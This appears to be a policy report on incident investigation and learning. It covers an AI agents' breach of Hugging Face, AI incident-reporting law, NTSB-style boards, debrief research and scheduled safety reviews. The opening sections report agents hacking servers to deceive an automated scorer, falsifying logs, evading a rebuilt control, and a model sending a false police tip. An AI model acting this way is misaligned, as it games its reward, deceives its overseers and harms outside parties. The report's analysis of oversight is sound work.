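OpenAI commissioned METR and Redwood to investigate the Hugging Face breach and limited the investigation to events between 7 and 13 July, Forlini reports. It gave them about 1,300 transcripts of agents' activity, including the agents' raw chain of thought, and arranged conversations with staff. METR said this set "an excellent precedent" for investigating misaligned AI, and it was more access than most companies give outsiders.

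The outside investigators, METR and Redwood, identified about 1,200 agents on the message board and found that some 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. They also found that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could deceive it. Nearly everyone, including OpenAI, had described the agents as looking for answers to the test, but METR and Redwood found that the agents could already produce an answer to any task.

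The right repair depends on what the agents were trying to do. A laboratory might hide the answers better if agents were looking for them, but if they were trying to deceive the scorer, it needs to look at what its training rewards.

The dates nevertheless excluded the decisions that most needed outside review. The window opened on the day OpenAI resumed its evaluations, so it left out the May warnings, the June decision to let the run continue and the hurried rebuild of the server. It closed six days before the alert that led OpenAI to discover what its agents had done. METR and Redwood could therefore explain how the agents behaved, but the public has to rely on OpenAI to explain why people failed to stop them. OpenAI's own report also omitted the prompt its researchers had given the agents, and the company did not respond when Forlini asked about it.

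Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI say that, as far as they know, everyone who examined the incident did so with OpenAI's consent. This is slightly overstated, since Hugging Face had examined its own servers and published the results in July, though it could not look inside OpenAI. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* quotes their argument for a federal body modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

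The NTSB investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States and serious accidents in other kinds of transport. Congress made it fully independent of the Department of Transportation in the 1970s so that it could criticise the department's own agencies. It can subpoena evidence, and aircraft operators must preserve wreckage and records for it. It cannot make rules, so it publishes a probable cause and recommends changes to regulators and companies.

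The NTSB depends on the companies it investigates. Under its "party system", the manufacturer and airline supply engineers to help establish the facts, although the board writes the analysis itself. The manufacturer's engineers know the aircraft best, but their employer may have the most to lose, a conflict of interest that a RAND study of the board warned about in 2000. By law, lawyers for the victims cannot introduce the board's finding of probable cause in a suit for damages, though they can use much of the factual evidence. Companies can therefore help to establish the facts without the board's conclusion being used against them in such a suit.

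### Collecting near misses

Accident boards mostly begin work after harm has occurred. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), introduced earlier in Tamuz's account of the Boeing 757, exists largely because one airline's warning did not reach another. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United told its own pilots, but no system existed to tell TWA's.

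The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could punish them. NASA, which had no such power, took over collecting the reports the following year through the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). A pilot who files within ten days can avoid a penalty for an inadvertent violation, but not for a deliberate one, a crime or an accident. ASRS also warns the industry about urgent hazards and publishes a searchable database.

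Pilots therefore have a selfish reason to report their own slips, which they might not do out of duty. The system collects much less information about hazards that pilots never notice.

Removing names from reports would hide their sources less well in an AI version of ASRS. Thousands of crews fly similar aircraft, so removing the names from an ASRS report usually hides who sent it. But only a handful of companies train the most advanced models, so anyone in the field could guess which one had reported 1,200 agents sharing a message board.

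### What AI developers must report

As of December 2026, no US federal law generally requires AI developers to report such incidents. California has required it since January under its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which applies to companies that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026). A large developer that fails to report risks a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

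The statute sets a high threshold. It covers a loss of control that causes death or injury, and harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round safety controls, but only if the deception demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk, so agents that falsify their own logs do not meet the threshold on that basis alone. The Hugging Face breach injured nobody, and state officials said that it did not meet the threshold. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, points out that Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill before signing this one.

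The European Union's rules come closer to covering the breach. Article 55 of its AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. However, The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that this duty applies once a company places a model on the market. OpenAI says an internal research model that it never released drove most of the attack, but the company notified the EU anyway.

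A separate EU duty, in Article 73, covers AI systems in high-risk uses such as medical devices. Mondaq's *European Commission Issues Draft Guidance Issued On Serious Incident Reporting* (2025) gives deadlines of two to fifteen days, depending on the harm, and a start date of August 2026. The EU has since postponed its main high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), so this duty has so far had little practical effect.

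In the US, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's standards body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published ten voluntary practices on 16 October 2026 for incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes them in detail. The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's rules or safeguards, and a "control near-miss" as an event that creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident.

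These definitions would have covered the Hugging Face breach and probably the events of May and June. They exclude cases where an outsider tricked the agent, which the agencies count as instructed actions.

Much of the advice is about investigation. Developers should keep model weights, logs and reasoning traces, check important facts with people and with models from a different family, and look for similar agents that may have been involved. Before restarting, they should confirm that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it. A replay is sensible, but it tests only the route the agents took last time. In July, OpenAI's rebuilt server blocked the known route, but the agents found another.

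The agencies also ask developers to share incidents and near misses with NIST and the NSA. The White House's new Super Intelligence Force went further in October, telling companies that they must disclose incidents immediately. According to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, the published account mentions no penalty and no way of checking compliance. A company could therefore reasonably treat disclosure as voluntary.

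California's binding 15-day deadline runs from discovery, so a company with poor monitoring can comply and still be very slow. According to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents*, an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, and Anthropic did not notice for 72 days.

### Proposals to close the gaps

In GovAI's policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, Zaheed Kara argues that state and EU rules do not reliably lead anyone to report incidents like the recent ones, investigate them independently or share the lessons. The public learned of the recent incidents from AI companies' own disclosures, independent researchers, government evaluators and the companies that agents had breached. The EU, for example, received OpenAI's notification but does not require an outside investigation.

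The brief would extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It would require independent investigations of serious cases and specify what data companies must keep. Developers would also have to plan repairs, and someone would check that they carried them out.

The recommendation on training and evaluation seems the hardest to argue with, since the worst incidents of 2026 occurred during those stages. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that even OpenAI now wants SB 53 to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation. Near misses are harder to define. Agents attempt so many things that a loose definition could overwhelm a small agency with trivial reports, while a strict one would bring back the problem with California's threshold.

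LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, notes that the laws in California, New York and Illinois require reports but do not settle what investigation follows or what evidence developers must keep. Without a rule on evidence, a company can report on time and still delete the logs before anyone asks for them.

GovAI also suggests trying "safe harbour" arrangements, which would give companies some legal protection for reporting early and candidly. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that companies may need this protection because a report of what engineers knew, and when, is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to a safety researcher. As the NTSB's arrangement suggests, a safe harbour could be limited to protecting the report itself, leaving the underlying facts open to the courts.

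US Senator Ed Markey has introduced the Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act. The president would appoint the board's five members, and the Senate would confirm them. According to ExecutiveGov, the board could issue subpoenas and would have to publish its findings, but it would not regulate. It would also run a voluntary, anonymised system for reporting near misses.

The bill had not become law by December 2026 and will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January. A rival House bill, the ROOT CAUSE Act, would put a board inside CISA. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents* reports that this board would need a majority vote to open an investigation and could not assign civil or criminal liability.

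The wording of these bills affects which incidents companies must report. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would make companies report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security, but only those "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The bill's sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, which may have been exempt because it began inside a structured test.

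### The case against a new investigator

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and vice chair of the White House group, warns that Congress could write rules that "kill the industry", according to the Straits Times' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*. He was talking about regulation in general, so his warning is a weak argument against a board that can investigate but not regulate. Subpoenas and interviews would take up companies' time, but they would be unlikely to put companies out of business.

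Duplication is a more serious objection. Alabama's attorney general has already sent OpenAI a subpoena, and 15 states have told the company to preserve documents. Another investigator could mean more lawyers, and engineers could become more guarded each time they recount what happened. Arnold and Llerena propose setting clear triggers for an investigation and giving one agency priority. That would help with federal inquiries, but Congress would find it politically difficult to make state prosecutors wait.

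A public board would also have to withhold some details, because a full account of how agents escaped could teach someone else how to do it. Outsiders could not then check the board's reasoning. The board would need to hire people who understand frontier models, and AI companies can pay them far more than a government agency can. Opponents could reasonably prefer to give NIST's existing AI centre more staff and the power to demand evidence. That might be quicker, but the centre also works with the companies on voluntary testing, and they may share less with it if it can also investigate them.

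Speed is also a problem, because the NTSB usually takes one to two years to complete a major investigation, and an AI company may have replaced the model several times by then. But the NTSB publishes early facts within weeks and can issue urgent recommendations before it finishes. Many of the causes would also outlast the model, so it would still be useful two years later to know who had the authority to stop the run in June and why they did not use it.

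## Whether debriefs improve later performance

A debrief is a structured discussion of a completed task or event by those who took part. Some organisations call it an after-action or after-event review. They can hold it the same afternoon, whereas a major accident investigation can take two years. In Schön's terms, a debrief is organised reflection-on-action.

Debriefs are short and frequent, so researchers can test them in controlled studies, which is rarely possible with accident investigations. On average, people perform better with debriefs than without them. But most of the tests took place in training, so it is hard to know how much debriefs help after a real safety incident.

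### How a debrief works

The US Army developed the method in the 1970s. Until then, senior officers lectured soldiers on how an exercise had gone, usually in a negative tone. According to *Enhancing your practice*, an article on debriefing in radiology, the Army came to think these lectures made units perform worse. In the new format, the leader asks open questions and the soldiers work out for themselves what happened and why.

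*Debriefs* (Allen, Reiter-Palmon and colleagues, 2018) sets out the sequence the Army uses at its training centre. That sequence would suit the invented morphine overdose, in which a nurse hung a bag five times as strong as the pump was set for. Suppose she holds a debrief with the nurse who checked the pump, the nurse who noticed the patient's slow breathing and the doctor who treated him.

They start with what they intended, which was to give the patient the prescribed dose. Next they agree on what happened, moment by moment, from hanging the bag to giving the antidote. Then they ask what caused the good results as well as the bad. The new bags looked like the old ones, and neither nurse compared the pump's setting with the label, but somebody was watching the patient's breathing.

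Then they decide what to do differently and what to keep. They might agree that whoever checks a pump will read the strength aloud from the bag. Finally, they look ahead to the next shift, which is urgent here because other patients may be connected to the same bags.

In *After-Action Reviews and Long-Term Performance*, Muñoz, Cortéz and colleagues (2022) asked similar questions of students who had practised escaping a burning building in a computer game. The students gave specific answers, for instance that they had wasted time trying to put out fires, or that they planned to tackle only the necessary ones next time.

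An investigation of the overdose would cover much more than the debrief. The four people in the debrief rely mostly on their own memories and cannot test the pump or demand emails from other departments. They meet mainly to improve their own performance, whereas investigators look for causes that may lie well beyond the ward.

Debriefs vary in formality. Allen and colleagues describe the "post-fall huddle", in which hospital staff answer set questions about the root cause of a patient's fall, record the answers and share them with the rest of the organisation. Fire crews often just talk informally after each call.

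A debrief of this kind also differs from a stress debriefing, which is meant to help people cope with a traumatic event. One hospital held both after the 2020 explosion in Beirut's port. *Beirut Port Blast* describes psychological sessions within 72 hours for the staff who had responded, then technical debriefs about three weeks later on how the response had gone. The evidence below concerns only technical debriefs.

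### What the meta-analyses found

In a 2013 meta-analysis of debriefs, Scott Tannenbaum and Christopher Cerasoli combined 46 samples containing 2,136 individuals or teams and found an average effect of d = 0.67. In 2020, Nathanael Keiser and Winfred Arthur analysed 107 effects from 61 studies, covering 915 teams and 3,499 individuals, and found d = 0.79. The later analysis presumably includes many of the earlier studies, so the two results are not independent.

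The statistic d expresses the difference between two group averages in units of the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around their average:

d = (average with debriefs − average without) ÷ standard deviation

If the standard deviation on a test is 10 points, d = 0.79 means that the debriefed group scores 7.9 points higher on average.

We can also convert d into the chance that a randomly chosen debriefed performer outscores a randomly chosen undebriefed one. If both groups' scores are normally distributed with the same spread, the difference between two such scores has a standard deviation √2 times that of a single score, so this chance is Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. For d = 0.79 it is Φ(0.56), or about 71%, compared with 50% if debriefs had no effect. That is a substantial effect for a short conversation, although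 the undebriefed performer would still do better about 29% of the time.

People more often quote the 2013 result as a 25% improvement in performance, as Allen and colleagues do, which is easy to misread as a 25% rise in scores. The percentages Tannenbaum and Cerasoli published match a shift in rank. With d = 0.67, the average debriefed performer would do better than about 75% of undebriefed ones, 25 percentage points above the median. The gain in score depends on the test. If crews average 70 points with a standard deviation of 5, d = 0.67 adds about 3.4 points, an improvement of less than 5%.

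The average effects also depend on what the studies measured. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli counted only performance, but included people's ratings of it. Studies that relied on subjective ratings found an average effect of 1.07, compared with 0.58 for those that used objective measures such as simulator scores. Keiser and Arthur's average covers attitudes, knowledge and teamwork as well as task performance, according to QIC-WD's *After-Action Reviews* (2021), a summary of their findings for child welfare agencies. The 71% figure is therefore only a rough guide to who would do the job better.

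### When debriefs seem to work best

Three of the 46 samples in the 2013 meta-analysis had very large effects, between 2.83 and 4.71. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli found nothing in the methods or subject matter to explain them, so they published results with and without the three samples. Removing them changes several of the comparisons.

| Type of debrief or study | Samples | d, all samples | d, without the outliers |
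|---|---|---|---|
| All | 46 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Aimed at the team, team's performance measured | 10 | 1.20 | 0.55 |
| Aimed at the team, individuals' performance measured | 6 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| With a facilitator | 34 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| Without a facilitator | 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Simulated task | 40 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| Real work | 6 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

Without the outliers, the effect was smaller than the headline figure but fairly consistent. Most of the remaining variation between samples was what one would expect from small studies. The estimated range for 80% of true effects was 0.35 to 0.73, which would give the debriefed performer a 60% to 70% chance of doing better.

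Tannenbaum and Cerasoli concluded that debriefs work best when the participants, aim and measure are aligned, as when a team meets to improve the team and researchers then measure the team's performance. This is plausible because a debrief about how a crew communicates may do little for one member's technical skill. But most of the apparent advantage came from the outliers. Without them, the aligned team debriefs had an effect of 0.55 against 0.41, a modest difference between small groups of studies.

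The evidence on facilitators is even weaker, because only two samples had no facilitator. According to QIC-WD's summary, Keiser and Arthur found that debriefs about team performance worked better when the team led them, while individuals did better with an expert.

More recent research has not settled the matter. *Exploring in-person self-led debriefings for groups of learners in simulation-based education* (2024) covers 18 studies, whose results often conflict. Nine found self-led debriefs as good as facilitator-led ones on some measures, but five of those nine also found them significantly worse on others. Only two studies found that self-led debriefs had any significant advantage. In the four studies that combined the two, the combination did at least as well as either alone.

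The two meta-analyses also seem to disagree about recordings. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli found that debriefs had almost the same effect with or without video and similar aids. Keiser and Arthur found that debriefs were particularly effective when people reviewed an objective record of the event, although the record mattered less when an expert led an individual's debrief. Keiser and Arthur's finding is plausible for safety incidents, because people are often mistaken about what happened. In the overdose, the two nurses had made the same mistake, so comparing their memories would only have confirmed it, but they would have discovered it by looking at the bag.

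Keiser and Arthur (2022), in *A meta-analysis of task and training characteristics*, found debriefs particularly effective for complex tasks that give people little feedback as they work. This is encouraging, because operators in a serious incident often can't tell whether their actions are helping.

Averaging the studies' results doesn't remove their weaknesses. In 29 of the 46 samples in the 2013 meta-analysis, researchers compared people only with their own earlier performance, so practice could account for some of the gain. The other 17 had a separate comparison group and showed a similar effect, which makes practice a less likely explanation, but researchers often hadn't randomly assigned people to the groups. The Australian Catholic University rates the quality of the 2013 evidence as modest in its guide for teachers.

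### Reviewing what went right

People look for mistakes after a failure but tend not to review a success. In *After-Event Reviews*, Ellis and Davidi (2005) tested whether it helps to review successes as well as failures. They studied 98 soldiers in an elite Israeli unit who were learning to navigate on foot. Each soldier memorised a route, then tried to reach several points along it alone and without a map. The score depended almost entirely on how many points he found and how fast he moved.

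After each exercise, a commander spent about 14 minutes debriefing each soldier. In the second week of training, one company continued with the army's usual method, in which commanders asked only about problems and failures. In the other company, commanders also asked which decisions had led to success.

Average scores rose in both companies over the three exercises that Ellis and Davidi analysed, even though the exercises were getting harder. They rose from 46 to 76 in the company that reviewed both successes and failures, and from 54 to 71 in the company that reviewed only failures.

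This result is suggestive but not strong. Ellis and Davidi report a p-value of .05 for the difference in improvement, but their test statistic corresponds to about .055, just short of the usual threshold for significance. The army also assigned whole companies to each method, so the experiment in effect compared two companies, and better commanders in one of them could have produced the same result. Some of the difference might also come from a low-scoring group catching up, although that would not explain why it overtook the other.

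Before the experiment, the ten soldiers interviewed from each company named about seven causes for a failure but only about four for a success. After one company had spent a week reviewing successes, its soldiers named about seven causes for a success as well, while those in the other company still named four. When the second company adopted the new method later in the course, its number also rose to about seven. This makes it more likely that the questions themselves changed how soldiers explained their successes, although the longer lists of causes were not necessarily more accurate.

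The army would not allow a control group without debriefs, so the experiment provides evidence about what to discuss in a debrief, but not about whether debriefing helped at all.

The safety argument for reviewing successes is strongest when the success was partly luck, as when a crew recovers from a Boeing 757's wake. A debrief that looks only for errors may find none, but asking why the flight ended well would lead the crew to discuss the recovery and why it was needed.

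### Whether the benefit lasts

Most researchers test people soon after the debrief, but Muñoz and colleagues waited about 12 weeks. They randomly assigned 84 Chilean students to two groups, both of which practised the fire-escape game. One group held ten-minute debriefs in pairs after four of the sessions, while the other answered questions about unrelated reading passages. All the students later returned to play a similar game set in a hotel instead of an office.

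The debriefed students did not retain their skills any better. Their scores fell slightly more during the break and then recovered slightly faster, but both differences were small enough to be due to chance.

More surprisingly, the debriefed students improved no faster than the others even during the original training, once Muñoz and colleagues allowed for their higher starting scores, so there was little benefit to lose afterwards. Yet the debriefed students thought they had learned more. After the last training session, they rated their understanding of their results and goals at 4.90 out of 5, against 4.47 in the other group, a difference of about one standard deviation.

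One trial with 84 students does not outweigh two meta-analyses, and the debrief may have had little to add because the game already displayed a score after every attempt. The trial is still a reason not to judge debriefs by whether participants say they found them useful.

Muñoz and colleagues found only one earlier study that had isolated the long-term effect of debriefs. Morgan and colleagues (2009) trained anaesthetists to manage emergencies in a realistic simulator. Six to nine months later, those who had received a debrief scored 3.5% higher than before, while the others' scores did not change. The gain was modest, but it came from debriefing a single practice session.

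Even 12 weeks is a long time by the standards of this research. Muñoz and colleagues cite a 2013 review of skill decay in which only three of 111 samples went 90 days or more without practice. A hospital worker may go years between serious incidents of the same kind.

### From training exercises to safety incidents

Only six of the 46 samples in the 2013 meta-analysis came from real work. Their average effect was about as large as in simulations, which is somewhat reassuring, but better performance at work does not necessarily mean fewer accidents. Newer research is still largely based on training. *A systematic review of technology in the after-action review (or debrief)* (Keiser) covers 91 studies and reports that technology helped to run the task under review in 92% of the debriefs. *Clinical team debriefing post-critical events* (Imperio, Ireland and colleagues, 2024) still describes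 debriefing after real medical emergencies as under-researched.

Debriefs can be studied during real work. Seelandt, Schneider and colleagues (2024), in *Effective debriefings in the clinical setting*, observed anaesthesia teams in a Swiss hospital as they anaesthetised two patients, with an app-guided debrief in between. But a team may do better with the second patient because its members have just worked together on the first, so a design like this needs comparison teams that skip the debrief.

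Training differs from rare incidents largely because it is repeated. The soldiers tried out each day's lessons in the next exercise, so they had a fair chance of discovering a wrong one. After a rare incident, a wrong lesson may survive for years. Allen and colleagues warn that a poor debrief can reinforce an inaccurate account of events, spread responsibility so widely that nobody holds it, and lead to groupthink. The nurses, for example, might all agree that their colleague should have read the label, and then not look for other causes.

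The case for debriefs is therefore stronger where people use the same skills in ordinary work. Firefighters attend many small fires for every disaster, and a crew that debriefs after each call can practise communicating and dividing up tasks. It is reasonable to expect some of this practice to help in a major fire, though a crew's performance on routine calls does not show how it will cope when the radio fails.

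Serious incidents also tend to involve several departments, whereas the average team in the 2013 studies had about five members, who had usually all been present for the whole task. A debrief of OpenAI's on-call staff in June 2026 could have improved how they handled the next alert, but they would not have learned from it about the message board another team had noticed in May unless someone had invited that team.

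The Beirut hospital dealt with this by including people from across the organisation in its technical debriefs. The director of quality, safety and risk management led the discussions. Participants included the heads of emergency medicine and surgery, the director of nursing, and the managers responsible for patient registration and computer systems. A group like that can compare what happened in different places, and its members can authorise many of the changes they decide on.

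Most debriefs don't include anyone with that authority. The nurses can agree to read labels aloud, but they can't stop the purchasing manager from releasing bags that don't match the pumps.

Suppose mismatched bags reach the ward 20 times a year and nurses miss one mismatch in ten, resulting in two overdoses a year. Even if debriefs halved the nurses' errors, there would still be one overdose a year. A rule that purchasing may not release new bags until engineers have updated the pumps would prevent nearly all 20 mismatches. But if the ward measured only the share of mismatches that nurses missed, the debriefs would look like the more successful reform.

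Inviting senior managers to every debrief would add authority, but junior staff might say less in front of them. It may be better for the crew to meet alone first and send a short list of problems it cannot solve to someone who can. This can work on a large scale. *How organizations learn*, a study of post-flight reviews in an Israeli F-16 squadron, describes lessons for the individual pilot, the squadron and the whole air force. The study examines how the reviews worked, so it does not show whether they reduced the squadron's accidents.

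An organisation can also hold the debrief, write down the right lesson and then fail to act on it. CBS News' *Learning in the Thick of It* describes a manufacturing executive who read the review of a failed project that had stumbled twice before. He realised that the team was "discovering" the same mistakes again.

None of this is a good reason to skip debriefs. The average debrief in the 2013 studies took 18 minutes, or about an hour and a half of staff time for a team of five. Even an effect much smaller than 0.67 could justify that time if it helped people respond better to emergencies. It would not justify cancelling an investigation, or assuming that a hazard is gone because the people who encountered it have discussed it.

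Testing directly whether debriefs prevent serious incidents would take a very large trial. If each hospital had one such incident every ten years on average, researchers would need to follow about 100 hospitals with debriefs and 100 without for five years to have an 80% chance of detecting that debriefs had halved the rate. Trials of more frequent errors, such as wrong pump settings, would be much easier to run.

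## Whether reviews on a fixed schedule improve learning

An organisation holds scheduled reviews of its work at fixed intervals, such as every month, whether or not an incident has occurred. It holds event-triggered reviews in response to a particular incident or near miss.

The debrief studies support the claim that reviewing helps, at least for performance in training. They offer almost no evidence that fixing the date of the review helps, because they mostly compared people who held a debrief with people who didn't. People who recommend regular reviews often merge these two claims.

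No known study has compared how many incidents follow scheduled reviews and event-triggered ones. A fair test would change only the timing. For example, a hundred hospital wards could use the same questions and spend the same number of hours on reviews each year, with half meeting monthly and the rest only after an incident. If the monthly wards spent more hours on reviews, they might do better for that reason alone.

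### Bursts of change

The best argument for fixing review dates in advance may come from research on new technology. In *Windows of Opportunity* (1994), Marcie Tyre and Wanda Orlikowski examined how three manufacturing and service organisations adapted new process technology after introducing it. They found that users had a fairly brief period in which to explore and modify the technology before routine limited further changes, whereas earlier writers had often assumed that such adaptation is gradual and continuous.

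*Exploiting Opportunities for Technological Improvement in Organizations*, an MIT Sloan Management Review article for managers, explains that users come to take a technology for granted, along with their own habits and assumptions about it, and then concentrate on getting the work done. Later, they often return to unresolved problems or take up new challenges, which produces further spurts of change.

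Suppose a hospital buys new morphine pumps with a confusing menu. The nurses complain about it in the first month, but by the sixth they have learned which entries to skip, and only a new nurse would still notice the problem. A review scheduled for the sixth month might get people to look at the menu again before it contributes to an overdose.

But Tyre and Orlikowski did not test whether a scheduled review leads people to reopen the question. Their findings could equally support holding most of the reviews early, perhaps after one week, one month and three months, while the pump is still unfamiliar. They also studied technology that organisations wanted to make productive, and users may have less reason to return to a safety fault.

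### Fifteen minutes of writing a day

*Learning by Thinking* (Di Stefano, Gino and colleagues, 2014) reports two laboratory experiments and a well-known field experiment that seems at first to provide direct evidence for scheduled reflection. The field experiment took place at Wipro, an Indian outsourcing company, among new customer service staff in training. *The powerful role of reflection in individual learning*, a blog post by the training company Cognician, gives the number of participants as 101.

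Dawn's *Keeping a diary can improve your skills* (2014) describes an experiment in which one group of employees stopped work 15 minutes early on most days to write about what they had learned that day. The control group carried on working. Dawn reports that the employees who wrote did 23% better in the final training test.

The researchers proposed that reflection helped because it improved people's understanding of the task and made them more confident in their ability. Greater confidence could be harmful as well as helpful in safety work. In the Chilean fire-escape experiment, students who held debriefs felt they had learned more but did not improve faster.

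The data may also be unreliable. A Harvard Business School inquiry concluded that one of the researchers, Francesca Gino, had committed research misconduct in four other papers. Journals have retracted all four, and Harvard revoked her tenure in May 2025. Gino denies falsifying data.

The reflection experiment is not one of those four papers, but that does not mean anyone has verified its data. The version that Di Stefano and colleagues posted in February 2023 is a working paper. Someone would need to compare the original data with Wipro's records or independently repeat the experiment. Until that happens, it seems wise to give the 23% little weight.

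Even if the result is sound, it concerns whether to reflect rather than when, because everyone in the reflection group wrote on the same daily schedule and nobody wrote only after a difficult call. The outcome was a test at the end of training, which is only indirect evidence about accident rates.

It may also be hard to keep such a habit going outside a training course, and scheduling reflections does not ensure that people do them. Rigolizzo and Zhu (2020), in *Motivating reflection habits and raising employee awareness of learning*, describe reflection habits as notoriously difficult to develop, especially for working adults. They asked 136 employees of a European bank to reflect twice a week for eight weeks, and tested whether people would engage more if they could look back at their earlier reflections.

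### Regular reviews in hospitals

Evidence from hospitals is more directly about safety, although hospitals usually combine regular reviews with other measures. In 2010 Julia Neily and colleagues published a study of surgery at 108 US veterans' hospitals. Seventy-four of them had trained their surgical teams to communicate better, including by holding a briefing before each operation and a debrief afterwards. Annual surgical mortality fell by 18% in those hospitals and by 7% in the 34 that had not yet had the training.

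That is an impressive difference in an important outcome. But the researchers did not assign hospitals to the training at random, and the training also covered checklists and how to challenge a colleague, so the debriefs' own contribution is unknown. The debriefs also followed each operation rather than fixed dates, so they resemble scheduled reviews only in that teams held them even when nothing had gone wrong.

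Safety huddles, which are short meetings about current risks, come closer to a fixed timetable. Cincinnati Children's Hospital introduced huddles three times a day as part of a system for spotting patients who were getting worse. Patrick Brady and colleagues reported in 2013 that late transfers to intensive care, in which staff had failed to recognise a child's decline in time, fell from 4.4 to 2.4 per 10,000 patient-days. The study had no comparison hospital, so other improvements may explain part of the fall. Staff also used the huddles mainly to discuss what might happen in the next few hours, so the meetings were as much planning as review.

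Doctors at teaching hospitals hold regular morbidity and mortality conferences, often every week or month, to discuss deaths and complications. In 2003 Edgar Pierluissi and colleagues published a study of 332 case presentations from these conferences in American teaching hospitals. In internal medicine, 37% of the cases involved an adverse event, meaning harm caused by treatment, compared with 72% in surgery. An error had caused the harm in 18% of the medical cases and 42% of the surgical ones.

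The medical conferences may still have been good teaching, since a rare disease is worth discussing even if everyone treated it correctly. But a department could hold its conference on time every month and hardly ever discuss its own mistakes. Surgeons met on a similar schedule and discussed errors far more often, so the choice of cases probably mattered more than the schedule.

### The nuclear industry's ten-year review

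Nuclear power has the most thorough scheduled review. In many countries, the operator of a nuclear plant carries out a periodic safety review every ten years, and the regulator then decides whether the plant may keep running and what the operator must improve. The European Union amended a directive in 2014 to require a review at least every ten years.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)'s current guide, published in 2013, sets out 14 "safety factors" to assess, including the plant's design, the actual condition of its equipment, ageing, hazards such as floods, experience at other plants, and the organisation's safety culture. Reviewers compare the plant with both modern standards and those it had to meet when it opened. They then consider the findings together, because several small weaknesses might add up to a serious one.

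The rationale for the ten-year interval is that the IAEA expects standards and scientific knowledge to change, equipment to age and experienced staff to leave over that time. Operators may also have made dozens of modifications that each seemed safe by itself. These changes may never cause an incident that leads to an investigation. The ten-year review is supposed to find them, while operators continue to investigate individual events as they occur.

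Periodic reviews do lead to physical changes. In February 2021, the French regulator set conditions for operating the country's 32 oldest reactors beyond their fourth ten-year review. The operator, EDF, had to make improvements, including a way to hold and cool molten fuel if it escaped from the reactor vessel. But it was to make them reactor by reactor, as each review came due, until 2031.

A scheduled review can also identify a hazard that the organisation then fails to fix in time. The 1998 annual safety review of the Blayais plant, on France's Atlantic side, found that its sea walls needed to be higher. EDF planned the work for 2000, then postponed it until 2002. On 27 December 1999, a storm drove water over the walls and flooded rooms containing safety equipment, disabling some of the pumps. The plant avoided a serious accident. More frequent reviews would not have helped, because EDF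 already knew the walls were too low.

Japan also had periodic safety reviews, but they did not ensure that the Fukushima Daiichi plant was adequately protected against the tsunami of March 2011. Afterwards the European Union ran "stress tests" on its reactors to assess how each plant would cope with events more extreme than those it was designed for. The European Commission reported in 2012 that practically all the plants needed safety improvements, although many had been through periodic reviews.

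Reviewers asked different questions in the two exercises, so this is weaker evidence for event-triggered review than it looks. Reviewers who check whether a plant can survive the worst flood it was designed for will not necessarily learn what happens in a worse one. If they had asked the stress-test questions at an ordinary ten-year review, they might have found the same weaknesses years earlier.

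It is much harder to say whether periodic reviews reduce accidents, because severe accidents are too rare for useful comparisons and countries with and without the reviews differ in many other ways. The United States does not require a ten-year review and relies on continuous oversight, with a separate examination when a plant applies to extend its licence. The available evidence is mostly a record of what reviewers found and what operators then changed.

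### How long a fault waits

Suppose that an organisation holds a review every three months, that faults arise evenly over time, and that each review catches every fault present. A review catches a fault almost immediately if it arose just before the review, but about three months later if it arose just after the previous one. The average delay is 1.5 months.

Real reviews miss things. Let *T* be the interval between reviews and *p* the chance that any one review catches a given fault. The fault waits *T*/2 on average for its first review. It then takes 1/*p* reviews on average to catch it, which adds 1/*p* − 1 further intervals. So:

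average time to detection = *T*(1/*p* − 1/2)

For a quarterly review, *T* is three months.

| Chance that each review catches the fault | Average time to detection | Faults still undetected after a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.5 months | 0% |
| 80% | 2.25 months | 0.2% |
| 50% | 4.5 months | 6% |
| 25% | 10.5 months | 32% |

A quarterly review that catches half the faults present each time takes 4.5 months on average to find a fault, three times as long as a perfect quarterly review. Switching to monthly reviews could gain nothing if the meetings are shorter and people prepare for them less carefully, because a monthly review that catches one fault in five also takes 4.5 months.

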